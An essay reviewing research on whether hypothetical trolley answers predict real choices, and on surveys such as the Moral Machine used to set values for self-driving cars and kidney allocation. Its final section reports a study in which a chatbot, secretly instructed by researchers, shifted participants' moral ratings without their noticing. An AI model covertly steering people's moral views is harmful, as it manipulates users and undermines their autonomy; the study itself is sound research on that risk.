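Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, set up a version of Switch in a laboratory at Ghent University. Students first rated how morally appropriate the sacrifice would be in ten hypothetical dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 5. One or two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The machine did not actually give any shocks, and the researchers told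 each student this straight afterwards.

Of the 192 students who made this choice, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene, and 66% of them said they would press it.

Greene's dual-process theory seems to predict the opposite, because real mice should provoke more emotion than imaginary ones, and on his theory emotion leads people to refuse the sacrifice. A defender could reply that redirecting a current, like turning a trolley, provokes little of the aversion people feel in Footbridge. That would explain why refusals did not increase, but not why they fell by half. The laboratory setting may have contributed to the fall. A clock was running down, an experimenter stood in the background, and the button was the only thing in the room for the student to use. The experimenter had told the students to choose freely, but they may still have felt a pressure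 to act that a person reading about the scene does not.

The ten earlier ratings did not reliably predict who would press the button. Neither did questionnaires about empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of difficult thinking, although students who scored high on either of the last two had been more willing to accept the hypothetical sacrifices. But students who had rated the sacrifices as more appropriate pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Their ratings apparently reflected something lasting, even if it didn't determine their choice. Since 84% of students pressed the button, many who had disliked the hypothetical sacrifices must have done so too.

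If psychopathy scores don't predict who presses, callousness is probably not the main reason for pressing. But this doesn't show that the students who pressed did so out of concern for the greater good, as Bostyn and colleagues infer. They could have had many other motives, including a wish to do what the experimenter seemed to expect.

*What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?* (Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang, 2019) cites three studies in which people also accepted the sacrifice more often when they acted it out in virtual reality than when they read about it. Participants in virtual reality know that they can't hurt anyone, so these experiments make the scene more vivid without making the consequences real. If vividness alone raises acceptance, it may explain some of the difference between the real and the imaginary mice.

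### What the critics said about the mice

The main dispute is over the claim that hypothetical answers predicted the imaginary choice but not the real one. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the sacrifice by 2.14 among students who imagined the mice and by 1.35 among those who saw them. A value of 1 would mean no link, and only the 2.14 differed significantly from 1. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt pointed out that this does not show that the two links differ, and they found no significant difference when they tested for one directly.

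In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept the point but say that their study was far too small for this test. They add that the real-life group was large enough to give at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. But their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 around the 1.35, so the true link could be absent or as strong as 2.14.

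The two groups also differed in timing. The students who imagined the mice answered the question straight after the ten dilemmas, while the others waited at least a week. People may try to be consistent with answers they gave a few minutes ago, which would strengthen the link in the hypothetical group for a reason unrelated to whether the mice are real.

Dillon Plunkett and Greene objected more generally that trolley dilemmas are for studying processes within people, such as whatever makes them treat Switch and Footbridge differently, and were never meant mainly to measure differences between people. A method can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. For example, we can learn something about fear from the fact that almost everyone jumps at a loud bang, but we can't learn who is brave. Bostyn and Roets replied that their comparison between real and imaginary mice was also a comparison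 between situations. That is fair, but the objection still makes the failed prediction weaker evidence that trolley research has missed something.

Colman and colleagues question whether the students believed in the shocks, since Stanley Milgram's experiments with fake electric shocks are so famous. When asked afterwards, the students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that the mice would get no shock. By then the timer had run out and nothing had happened, so they may have been exaggerating their earlier doubts. Only 12 said they had been completely certain, and leaving them out did not change the results. Still, for many students the choice was probably somewhere between real and hypothetical.

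Białek and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers may not predict what people do, but argue that predicting actions isn't their main use. Few of us will ever decide who lives or dies, but all of us judge people who do, and we choose friends and politicians partly on that basis. Hypothetical dilemmas can show what people think the moral rules are and how they will judge someone who breaks them. This is a good defence of the questionnaires, and it fits the experiments in which people placed more trust in those who refused to sacrifice someone. But it supports inferences only about how people judge others, not about how they would act themselves.

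Bostyn and Roets reply that situations like the trolley problem are more common than Białek and colleagues suppose, because every white lie sets a wrong against a greater good. This may be true, but it doesn't follow that we can infer from a person's answer to Switch whether she tells white lies.

### Real shocks to people

Bostyn and his colleagues later ran experiments with human victims and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants faced three people who were working with the researchers. Two of them would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that the three sat in silence with electrodes on their wrists, and that a participant could redirect the shock by walking up to the third person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their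 shoulder.

All the participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. This time, their answers predicted what they did. The research report calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's own essay calls the connection "only very modest".

One of the two studies varied how close the participants were to the possible victims, and the other varied whether the victims were men or women. Neither factor made a significant difference. The result for distance agrees with Greene's finding about the trapdoor and the remote switch, but not with the interactive videos, in which people were less willing to kill a man at close range. Perhaps distance matters more when the victim will die.

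After making their choice, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same decision again. About a third switched. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not predict the second. Two-thirds of participants could still repeat their choice if one option was much more popular in both rounds. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in each round 80% choose option A and 20% choose option B, and that a person's first choice has no bearing on the second. Then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, will switch.

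The participants may still have had settled attitudes. Most of those who switched between rounds did so to share the pain more fairly. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Someone who wants everyone to bear an equal share will redirect the shock in one round and leave it alone in the next. Her acts alone would look inconsistent, although she wanted the same thing both times. Trolley cases can't reveal this attitude because anyone who dies in the first round can't be spared in the second.

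Other reasons also fit poorly into the usual categories. Some participants left the shock with the pair because the two had each other for company, while the third person was alone. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. A researcher who sees only that these people did nothing might conclude that they had a rule against harming anyone. But those who thought that shared pain is easier to bear were comparing outcomes, though not just by counting the people in pain.

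### Meals for children

Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford studied real choices several years before the mouse experiment. In a 2014 study, summarised by Colman and colleagues, British and Chinese participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but one other child would lose a meal instead. Among the British, 80% clicked when the meals were real, while 91% said they would in a hypothetical version. Among the Chinese, the figures were 49% and 73%. Real consequences made people less willing to intervene, the opposite of what happened with the mice.

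In 2015, the same team compared what people judged permissible with what they did. In one version, participants could click a switch to protect the five meals. In another, modelled on Footbridge, they had to drag a photograph of a single child into the path of the threat. More people judged the act permissible in the switch version, but the number who carried it out did not differ significantly between the two. The usual difference in judgement appeared even though dragging a photograph takes no personal force.

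In that study, people's views on whether the act was right helped to predict whether they did it, even though the difference in judgements between the two versions did not appear in their behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the average for each version would have missed this link.

Bostyn and Roets argue that these studies do not closely resemble a trolley case. The researchers would not have donated the extra meals without the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever the participants did. The participants also never saw the children, who were on another continent and would eat or miss the meals weeks later. A child who misses an extra meal still loses something, but it is easier to think of this as a smaller gift than as an injury.

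### A trolley case with lives at stake

Bénabou and colleagues came closest to using human lives. They worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A donation of €380 pays for the treatment of five patients, one of whom would on average have died without it. They told participants that such a donation would go to patients in one Indian state unless they redirected it to another. Redirecting it would triple the money, enough to treat 15 patients and save three lives on average instead of one. On the screen, a skull moved along a track towards three figures, and participants could pull a slider to divert it towards one.

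Some participants made an entirely hypothetical choice. The others knew there was a one-in-ten chance that the researchers would carry out their decision. The researchers carried out 23 of these decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 patients.

Only 21% of the hypothetical group and 24% of the real group left the donation where it was. The final sample of 548 people was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference, so a gap as large as the one with the mice would probably have shown up. Participants also answered the ordinary trolley question in a separate session a week apart, and their answers to the two dilemmas correlated at 0.50. Bénabou and colleagues combined the two groups, but report that their results are the same with either group alone.

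This is the best evidence that a hypothetical answer can predict a real choice, though the charity dilemma is a mild form of the problem. Redirecting the money leaves one person without help so that three others get it, but it kills nobody. This is close to Foot's case of the scarce drug, where she thought the larger number should obviously be treated. The people who refused may have felt that the first group already had a claim to the money, or may have preferred to leave the default alone.

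### Does the same person keep to the same principle?

The charity dilemma was one of six dilemmas in which a better outcome required something many people consider wrong. The researchers started from a simple choice between giving €15 to children with cancer and giving €2 to another participant, and 93% chose the children. In four of the other five dilemmas, the researchers changed what participants had to do or give up to get the better result. The fifth used red traffic lights on a screen.

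| Choice | What the better outcome required | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Giving €2 to a participant who would then release a larger donation | 20% |
| Charity trolley | Redirecting the money from the smaller group of patients | 22% |
| Group donation | Abandoning a donation that others had already cancelled, so that someone got €2 | 32% |
| Traffic lights | Walking a figure through red lights, against the stated rule, to keep more money | 37% |
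| Lie | Telling another participant a lie that cost them €2 | 39% |
| Statement | Declaring "I support the destruction of the environment" | 44% |

Participants who refused in one game did not tend to refuse in most of the others, which is evidence against the view that some people generally stick to rules and others generally go by results. Choices in the charity trolley correlated at 0.16 with choices in the lying game and at no more than 0.06 with those in the other four. Half of the participants refused in two or three games, and hardly anyone refused in five or six. The weak correlation between the charity trolley and the lying game is also evidence against the idea that white lies are everyday trolley problems.

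Participants were much more consistent in a separate set of games about sharing money. People who gave more to charity also tended to trust, repay and cooperate with others more, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.65. Confusion does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers changed the six games so that the rule and the better outcome favoured the same choice, between 88% and 96% of a new group made that choice.

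Bénabou and colleagues conclude that the participants were drawn to both principles and settled each conflict according to the situation. People may instead have stable attitudes to particular rules. Someone may hate lying but not care about a traffic light on a screen. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart, because each participant played each game only once. If people gave the same answers a month later, their attitudes would be specific rather than unstable. The traffic lights are also an awkward test, because participants who broke the rule kept more money for themselves.

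A questionnaire about instrumental harm did predict choices in the charity trolley, as one would expect, since the two have similar content. People who refused to redirect the money were less willing to endorse harming some for the sake of others, with a correlation of −0.29. (The article's text gives −0.43, but in its table that is the figure for the ordinary trolley question.) The questionnaire predicted the other five choices poorly.

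### A dollar instead of a life

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether hypothetical answers predict later choices. He recruited 301 people who had answered six trolley questions online four or five years earlier. In the new dilemmas, bags of money on the tracks represented other participants' $1 bonuses. Participants made 15 choices with different numbers of bags on each track. Dickinson then picked groups at random and paid or withheld the bonuses according to one member's choice, which never put that member's own bonus at risk.

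Lopsided cases let Dickinson separate choices on which moral theories disagree from choices that hardly anyone would defend. Pulling the lever to destroy one bag instead of five is utilitarian, though a person with a rule against causing harm might refuse. Pulling it to destroy five bags instead of one does needless damage, and Dickinson calls this an immoral act of commission. He calls it an immoral act of omission to leave the lever alone when pulling it would destroy fewer bags. This second label is less fair because it also covers a person who refuses on principle to take one person's dollar to save five.

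People who, years earlier, had always chosen the fewest deaths were more likely to destroy the fewest bags every time (p = 0.003). Those who had let the larger number die at least once were more likely to let the trolley destroy the larger number of bags at least once (p = 0.035). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check only for a link in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. Dickinson had registered these predictions in advance, so the tests are legitimate.

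However, the result for omissions rests on very few people. Dickinson's published percentages imply that only about 14 of the 301 participants ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved bags. When there were bags on both tracks, about 87% always destroyed the smaller number. Because most participants behaved alike, their earlier answers could only help identify the exceptions. It is still notable that answers about death predicted anything about dollar bonuses more than four years later.

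People with "dark" traits such as psychopathy and sadism did not make more immoral choices, contrary to Dickinson's prediction. Like the mouse experiment, this suggests that dark traits matter less in real choices than in hypothetical ones. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, predicted choices better. High scorers more often saved the larger number and less often destroyed bags for no reason. They may have thought harder about the moral question, or just been less likely to misread the picture.

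### Why the results differ

| Choice | Accepted the sacrifice, hypothetical | Accepted the sacrifice, real | Did hypothetical answers predict the real choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to mice | 66% | 84% | No reliable link |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% | Not tested in these figures |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | Not tested in these figures |
| Tuberculosis treatment | 79% | 76% | Yes, for the ordinary trolley question |
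| Shock to people | No matching group | Not comparable | Yes, modestly |
| One-dollar bonuses | No matching group | Not comparable | Yes, on some measures |

Studies can compare the percentage of people who intervene in hypothetical and real dilemmas, or test whether each person's hypothetical answer predicts their real choice. Real consequences could make everyone somewhat less willing to intervene without changing who is most willing. Hypothetical answers would then be wrong about the average but still useful for comparing people. Or the percentages could match even though different people made up the majority each time. Bénabou and colleagues checked both and found little change in the average and a fairly strong link between individuals' hypothetical and real choices. Most of the other studies provide evidence on only one of the two.

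The size of the stakes doesn't by itself explain when hypothetical and real answers differ. They didn't differ significantly when lives were at stake, but they differed greatly over a missed meal. Nearness may matter more than size, since the patients were unidentified people in a distant country and the mice were a few feet away. Self-interest also seems to matter. When Bénabou and colleagues used the same charity but let people take money for themselves instead, real consequences changed the answers drastically.

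**The victims** differed too. Colman and colleagues suspect that people treat a choice about mice differently from one about children. Bostyn and Roets think it may matter whether the agent inflicts pain or takes away a benefit. This fits the contrast between the mice and the meals, but redirecting the tuberculosis donation also takes away a benefit, and the gap disappeared in that case. In the meals study, the gap was 11 points for British participants and 24 for Chinese participants, so the population can matter even when the victims and the stakes stay the same.

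**The number of choices** limits how well anything can predict them. A single act depends partly on mood, distraction and chance. Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives similar results each time, and they use this formula to estimate how far unreliability weakens a link:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the acts)

The ten ratings in the mouse experiment had a reliability of 0.86. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true correlation between an attitude and a kind of conduct is 0.4, and that a single press of the button has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would then be 0.4 × √(0.86 × 0.3), or about 0.20. If the researchers combined many choices and raised the reliability from 0.3 to 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.33. A weak correlation with one act therefore does not show that the attitude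 has little influence on conduct in general.

The mouse experiment had only 192 participants, and 84% of them did the same thing, so it could easily have missed a link of about 0.2. The shock experiments with human victims had four times as many participants and found a link. That makes it more likely that the mouse experiment missed a weak link than that there was none, although the change of victims could also explain the different results.

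The questions also differed. In the mouse experiment, the ten ratings were about whether other sacrifices would be appropriate, and the separate hypothetical group said what they would do with the mice. As Colman and colleagues point out, nobody said whether shocking the one mouse was right. The experiment therefore compared judgements about some cases with behaviour in another, and could not show whether students acted against their own judgement about shocking the mouse.

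To find that out, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they may, should and would redirect the shock, and then give them that choice some weeks later. Repeating the choice would help separate passing moods from settled attitudes, but the second round would need new victims, because some people would otherwise change their choice to be fair to whoever had already been hurt.

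## Surveys meant to tell machines what people value

An engineer who surveys the public before programming a self-driving car, or a system that helps allocate donated organs, might want to learn any of three things. Suppose she asks people whether a car that cannot stop should swerve away from a child and kill an old man instead. She might want to predict what people will say, so that the car does not outrage them. She might want to know what they would think after comparing the case with others and hearing the arguments. Or she might want a principle that explains both kinds of judgement and that the car could apply to cases her survey left out.

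A survey gives direct evidence only for predicting people's judgements. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), in discussing how to evaluate language models, distinguishes such prediction from applying a moral principle. Predicting means estimating P(j | q, π), the probability that members of a population π will give the judgement j when asked the question q. Applying a principle means reaching a judgement and justifying it by a valid argument from a stated moral theory. A program can do either without the other. It might correctly predict that three-quarters of people will spare a child but have no argument for sparing him, or it might argue validly from a theory that most people reject.

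### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The site shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on one of these outcomes to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The choice is forced, because there is no button for "unsure" or "it doesn't matter".

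Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. The researchers varied nine attributes. Six concern the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the characters are pedestrians or passengers, whether the car has to swerve to spare them, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

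A session has 13 dilemmas, two about each of the six attributes of the characters and one entirely random. The other three attributes vary at random in every dilemma. This makes about 26 million different dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice. Unlike in a minimal pair, several features change at once, so the researchers have to separate their effects statistically. They can do so because chance decides, for example, whether the young or the old are in the car's path, so a preference for staying on course will not be mistaken for a preference for the young.

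### The average marginal component effect

The researchers summarised each attribute by its average marginal component effect. This is the mean change in a group's chance of being spared when one attribute changes, averaged over all the values that the other attributes can take. For age:

effect of age = average of [P(spared | young, other attributes) − P(spared | old, same other attributes)]

Here is an invented example with two attributes. The percentages show how often people spare each group.

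| | The car spares them by staying on course | The car spares them by swerving |
|---|---|---|
| **Young group** | 80% | 70% |
| **Old group** | 30% | 20% |

Suppose people spare a young group 80% of the time when that means staying on course and 70% of the time when it means swerving. One group always dies, so they spare the old group 20% of the time when that means swerving and 30% of the time when it means staying on course. Being young raises a group's chance of survival by 50 points in both cases (80 − 30 for staying and 70 − 20 for swerving), so the effect of age is 0.50. The effect of staying on course is 0.10, because it raises the chance of survival by 10 points for both the young (80 − 70) and the old (30 − 20).

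The effect of age was 0.49. Each dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one, so a difference of 0.49 means that people spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%, not that 49% of people favour the young. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

These figures don't show how much people disagree. An effect of 0.50 would result if everybody spared the young in three out of four dilemmas, perhaps because other features sometimes mattered more, or if three-quarters of people always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. An effect of zero might mean that nobody cares about an attribute, or that two equally large groups have strong, opposite preferences about it.

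The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. In the main analysis, a dilemma about age never set two groups of the same age against each other. Awad and colleagues expect that if such dilemmas had equal weight, the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would halve, while the effects of swerving, legality and being a passenger would grow. So we can't conclude that people care eight times as much about age as about swerving.

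The calculation also assumes that earlier dilemmas do not affect a person's later answers, though experiments on order effects give reason to doubt this. The site shuffled the dilemmas, so earlier cases should not consistently favour one attribute, but they can still influence later answers.

### What people chose, and where

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of higher status, and very slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. When the researchers compared single characters with an ordinary adult, people were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and were less likely to spare the criminal than the dog.

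Nearly 493,000 users also gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion. None of these differences between users reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both tended to spare women, although the tendency was stronger among women.

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results. They found three clusters:

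- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and fit people. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

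The names of the clusters make them sound more definite than they are, since this method of grouping will produce clusters from almost any data. The researchers also rescaled the nine effects before grouping, so a small spread between countries on one attribute could count as much as a large spread on another. Where the preference for the young was weaker, respondents still favoured the young on average.

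A more basic worry is that the respondents selected themselves, as did those who answered the classic trolley cases on the same website. Awad and colleagues accept this, but point out that the clusters roughly match cultural groupings that other researchers had already found. Random clicking wouldn't produce that match, so it is good evidence that the data aren't mere noise. But it doesn't show that the survey correctly measured how strong any preference is in a whole country. French visitors could be much younger than the French in general and still differ from Japanese visitors in the expected way.

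### From choices to votes

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Awad described the original purpose of the project as purely descriptive. But he and some of his colleagues also worked on using the answers to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system from the choices of 1.3 million people on the site. It works roughly like this:

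1. Describe each possible outcome by a list of numbers, such as how many people survive and how many of them are children.
2. For each person, find the weights on those numbers that best fit her choices.
3. Average the weights across everybody.
4. When a new dilemma arises, multiply each number by its average weight, add up the results for each outcome, and choose the outcome with the highest total.

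The program uses the fitted weights to estimate how people would have voted on a dilemma that none of them has seen, since there is no time to hold an actual vote in the half-second before a crash.

The third step can treat a minority badly. Suppose that 70% of people care only about the number of survivors and 30% care only about saving the young. The average weights are then 0.7 and 0.3. In a dispute, one outcome is better for numbers by some amount *a* and the other is better for the young by some amount *b*. The minority gets its way only if 0.3*b* is greater than 0.7*a*. If *a* and *b* are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens in about 21% of disputes, although the minority makes up 30% of the population. (The example is invented. To be fair to averaging, the minority would never win if people voted on each dispute separately.)

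*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises the averaging step and argues that its problems do not disappear just because members of the same group also differ from one another. An engineer might give the minority's weights more influence, but she would then have to decide how much is fair, and she cannot determine that from the choices people made about the car.

It is also unclear why the winning outcome would be the right one. According to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), another team assumed that respondents were deciding as utilitarians and worked out how much utility they implicitly assigned to each kind of victim. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can make "credible" decisions, not that it maximises utility, which could be offered as a reason to call it moral. Their better defence is that people disagree about the correct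 principles and a car needs some procedure in the meantime. That is a reason to hold some kind of vote, but not a reason to count quick answers to an online game as the votes.

One could instead compare the answers with moral theories. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* takes 51,122 respondents who had completed all 13 dilemmas and counts how often each person's choices followed or broke the principles of different theories. These counts don't identify the principle behind the choices. Someone who spares five pedestrians over one passenger may want to minimise deaths, or may think that passengers should bear the risks of their own car.

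### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the forced choice had produced some of the Moral Machine's results. If you have to kill either a man or a woman, you can't say that sex shouldn't matter. They asked roughly 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program cars, using separate questions about age, sex and so on. Half could choose only which group to save, while the other half could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

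When respondents had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the third option sounded nicer because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. One could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal feature in question. With that wording, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex.

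Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 users of their own site. After finishing the dilemmas, these users could set a slider for each attribute, or leave it in the middle to express indifference. The table compares the three methods. "Reworded" marks figures from Bigman and Gray's second study.

| Attribute | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option |
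|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strong preference for more | Strong preference for more | Saving more was the most common answer |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | Strong preference for the young | About 80% chose equal treatment |
| Crossing legally | Moderate preference for the lawful | Strong preference for the lawful | 53.1% would spare the lawful (reworded) |
| Social status | Clear preference for higher status | Equal treatment most common | 84.7% chose equal treatment (reworded) |
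| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | Equal treatment most common | 88.8% chose equal treatment (reworded) |
| Sex | Weak preference for women | Equal treatment most common | 92.6% chose equal treatment (reworded) |

The methods give similar results on numbers of lives and differ most sharply on age. The sliders are not quite a neutral test, because each started at the position implied by the user's own choices. Someone who had just spared the young in every dilemma about age had to move the slider to say that age should not count, and might have felt inconsistent doing so. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among users who had moved each slider. This eases the concern but does not remove it, because those users had also just spent several minutes choosing whom the car should kill.

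Everyone seems to agree that the dilemmas were misleading about status. When people had to choose, they spared executives over homeless people, but then they said that status shouldn't matter. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices reveal an implicit bias, which users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. An engineer should use the dilemmas to predict snap choices, but to learn what people would endorse, she also needs to ask them.

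### The German rules and the rarity of such crashes

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German government published rules for automated driving. The rules give human life priority over animals, which fits the results of the Moral Machine survey, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But they prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the survey.

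Awad and colleagues say that a government which refuses to favour children must explain why and expect a strong backlash when a car kills some, but they do not say that the commission should give in. This may be good advice about public opinion, but it does not count against the commission's rule, which is partly meant to protect people whom a majority would sacrifice. The rule may not be unpopular either, if about 80% of people choose equal treatment when they can. The study *How does the method change what we measure?* gives surveys a suitably modest role. They can show where our intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, and can supply first estimates for formal models, but they are not a blueprint for a car.

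Critics also object that such crashes almost never happen. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often they happen, because drivers who die can't tell us whether they faced a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that we need to agree on a rule beforehand, however rare the cases are. This seems right, but the rule can also do harm in ordinary driving, because a car that swerves to save five people will sometimes swerve when its sensors have mistaken a shadow for a crowd.

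The Moral Machine cannot measure what people think about that risk, because it presents every death and every character's age as certain. Its car also cannot brake. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants in another survey preferred that a car stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result in the situation. Awad and colleagues themselves mention the more common problem of how a car should divide small risks among the people around it. That problem might be a better subject for a survey, though it is harder to illustrate.

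In the manuscript of their article, Awad and colleagues point out that they measured people's preferences before any self-driving car had faced a dilemma, and that these preferences may change once the victims are real people with names. Some researchers would therefore combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement, which *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" methodology. This makes mistaken intuitions less likely to be built into the car, but somebody still has to decide whose view to follow when the experts and the public disagree.

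### Who should get the kidney?

Hospitals need such decisions more regularly, because there are never enough kidneys for transplant. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists kidney exchange among the uses for collective moral judgements and cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. A program looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several combinations may tie.

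Freedman's team used public judgements to break these ties. They first asked people which features of a patient ought to matter, a step that the Moral Machine skipped. They then asked others to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. From the choices they estimated a weight for each type of patient, using a standard model in which

P(people choose A over B) = weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B)

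With invented weights of 1 for a young patient and 0.25 for an older one, for example, the model implies that people choose the young patient 80% of the time. The program used the weights only to choose between combinations with equal numbers of transplants. This limits the damage if the public's judgements are poor, because the program never reduces the total number of transplants to favour a more popular type of patient.

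Learning a weight still assumes that people have a settled preference. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer to make it.

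This inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict people's answers. If a woman chooses patient A in 85% of sessions and patient B in the rest, and nothing the researchers record explains the difference, no model's expected accuracy on that question can exceed 85%. The inconsistency also leaves the engineer unsure which answer the model should give. The woman's usual answer may be her real view and the exceptions mistakes. Or she may have reconsidered between sessions, in which case her latest answer is the best evidence of what she would say on reflection. Kierans and colleagues mention the same difficulty for researchers who judge a program against human answers.

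A model can predict most of a person's choices and still be wrong about how she makes them. Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney and why. Participants weighed the same features differently and used various rules of thumb to simplify the choice. Some changed their minds along the way, and some lacked confidence in their answers, sometimes because they wanted information the researchers had not supplied.

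Simple models have trouble with such reasoning because they give each feature a fixed weight. For example, a man might ignore age unless the patients are at least 20 years apart, and then always favour the younger. A model with a fixed weight per year would treat a 15-year gap as three-quarters as important as a 20-year gap, although he ignores the 15-year gap entirely. The model may get most of his choices right if the survey includes few 15-year gaps, and then fail in a hospital where they are common. Twenty interviews can't show how many people reason this way, but they do suggest that researchers should ask people for their reasons before choosing the form of the model.

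### Conversations that move the answers

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

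After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to push the rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below 5. (For a rating of exactly 5, the direction was random.) In the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the same wrong again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

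| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the harmless one, and the researchers conclude that they did not notice the influence.

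The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives a 9 on a bad day is likely to give a lower rating next time, even without talking to the chatbot. To check for this drift, Teng and colleagues split the ratings from the harmless rounds into high and low ones. Neither group had moved just after the conversation, so the chatbot's immediate effect looks real. Two weeks later, however, the high ratings had fallen in the harmless rounds too. The persuaded ratings had not changed since the conversation, which the researchers take as evidence of lasting persuasion. But if the high ratings from the harmless rounds were falling towards the persuaded ones, some of the apparent lasting effect may be drift.

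Another weakness of the comparison is that participants in the harmless rounds did not discuss the wrong at all. Five minutes' thought about the manager's reasons might have softened their ratings without any persuasion. The chatbot also had no reliable effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which is some reason to doubt that it changed their values very deeply.

Even the short-term result should worry anyone who wants to collect moral judgements through a chatbot. An interviewer that asks follow-up questions can learn people's reasons, as Keswani and colleagues did, but its questions may also push the answers in one direction. If people take moral advice from a system and researchers then survey them to set that system's values, the survey will partly measure the advice. Researchers can reduce the risk by recording a first answer before the conversation and by giving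 some participants a chatbot that argues the other way. The Moral Machine at least collected most of its answers before such conversations were common. Researchers now also use its figures as a benchmark for language models, as in Takemoto's (2026) *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*.

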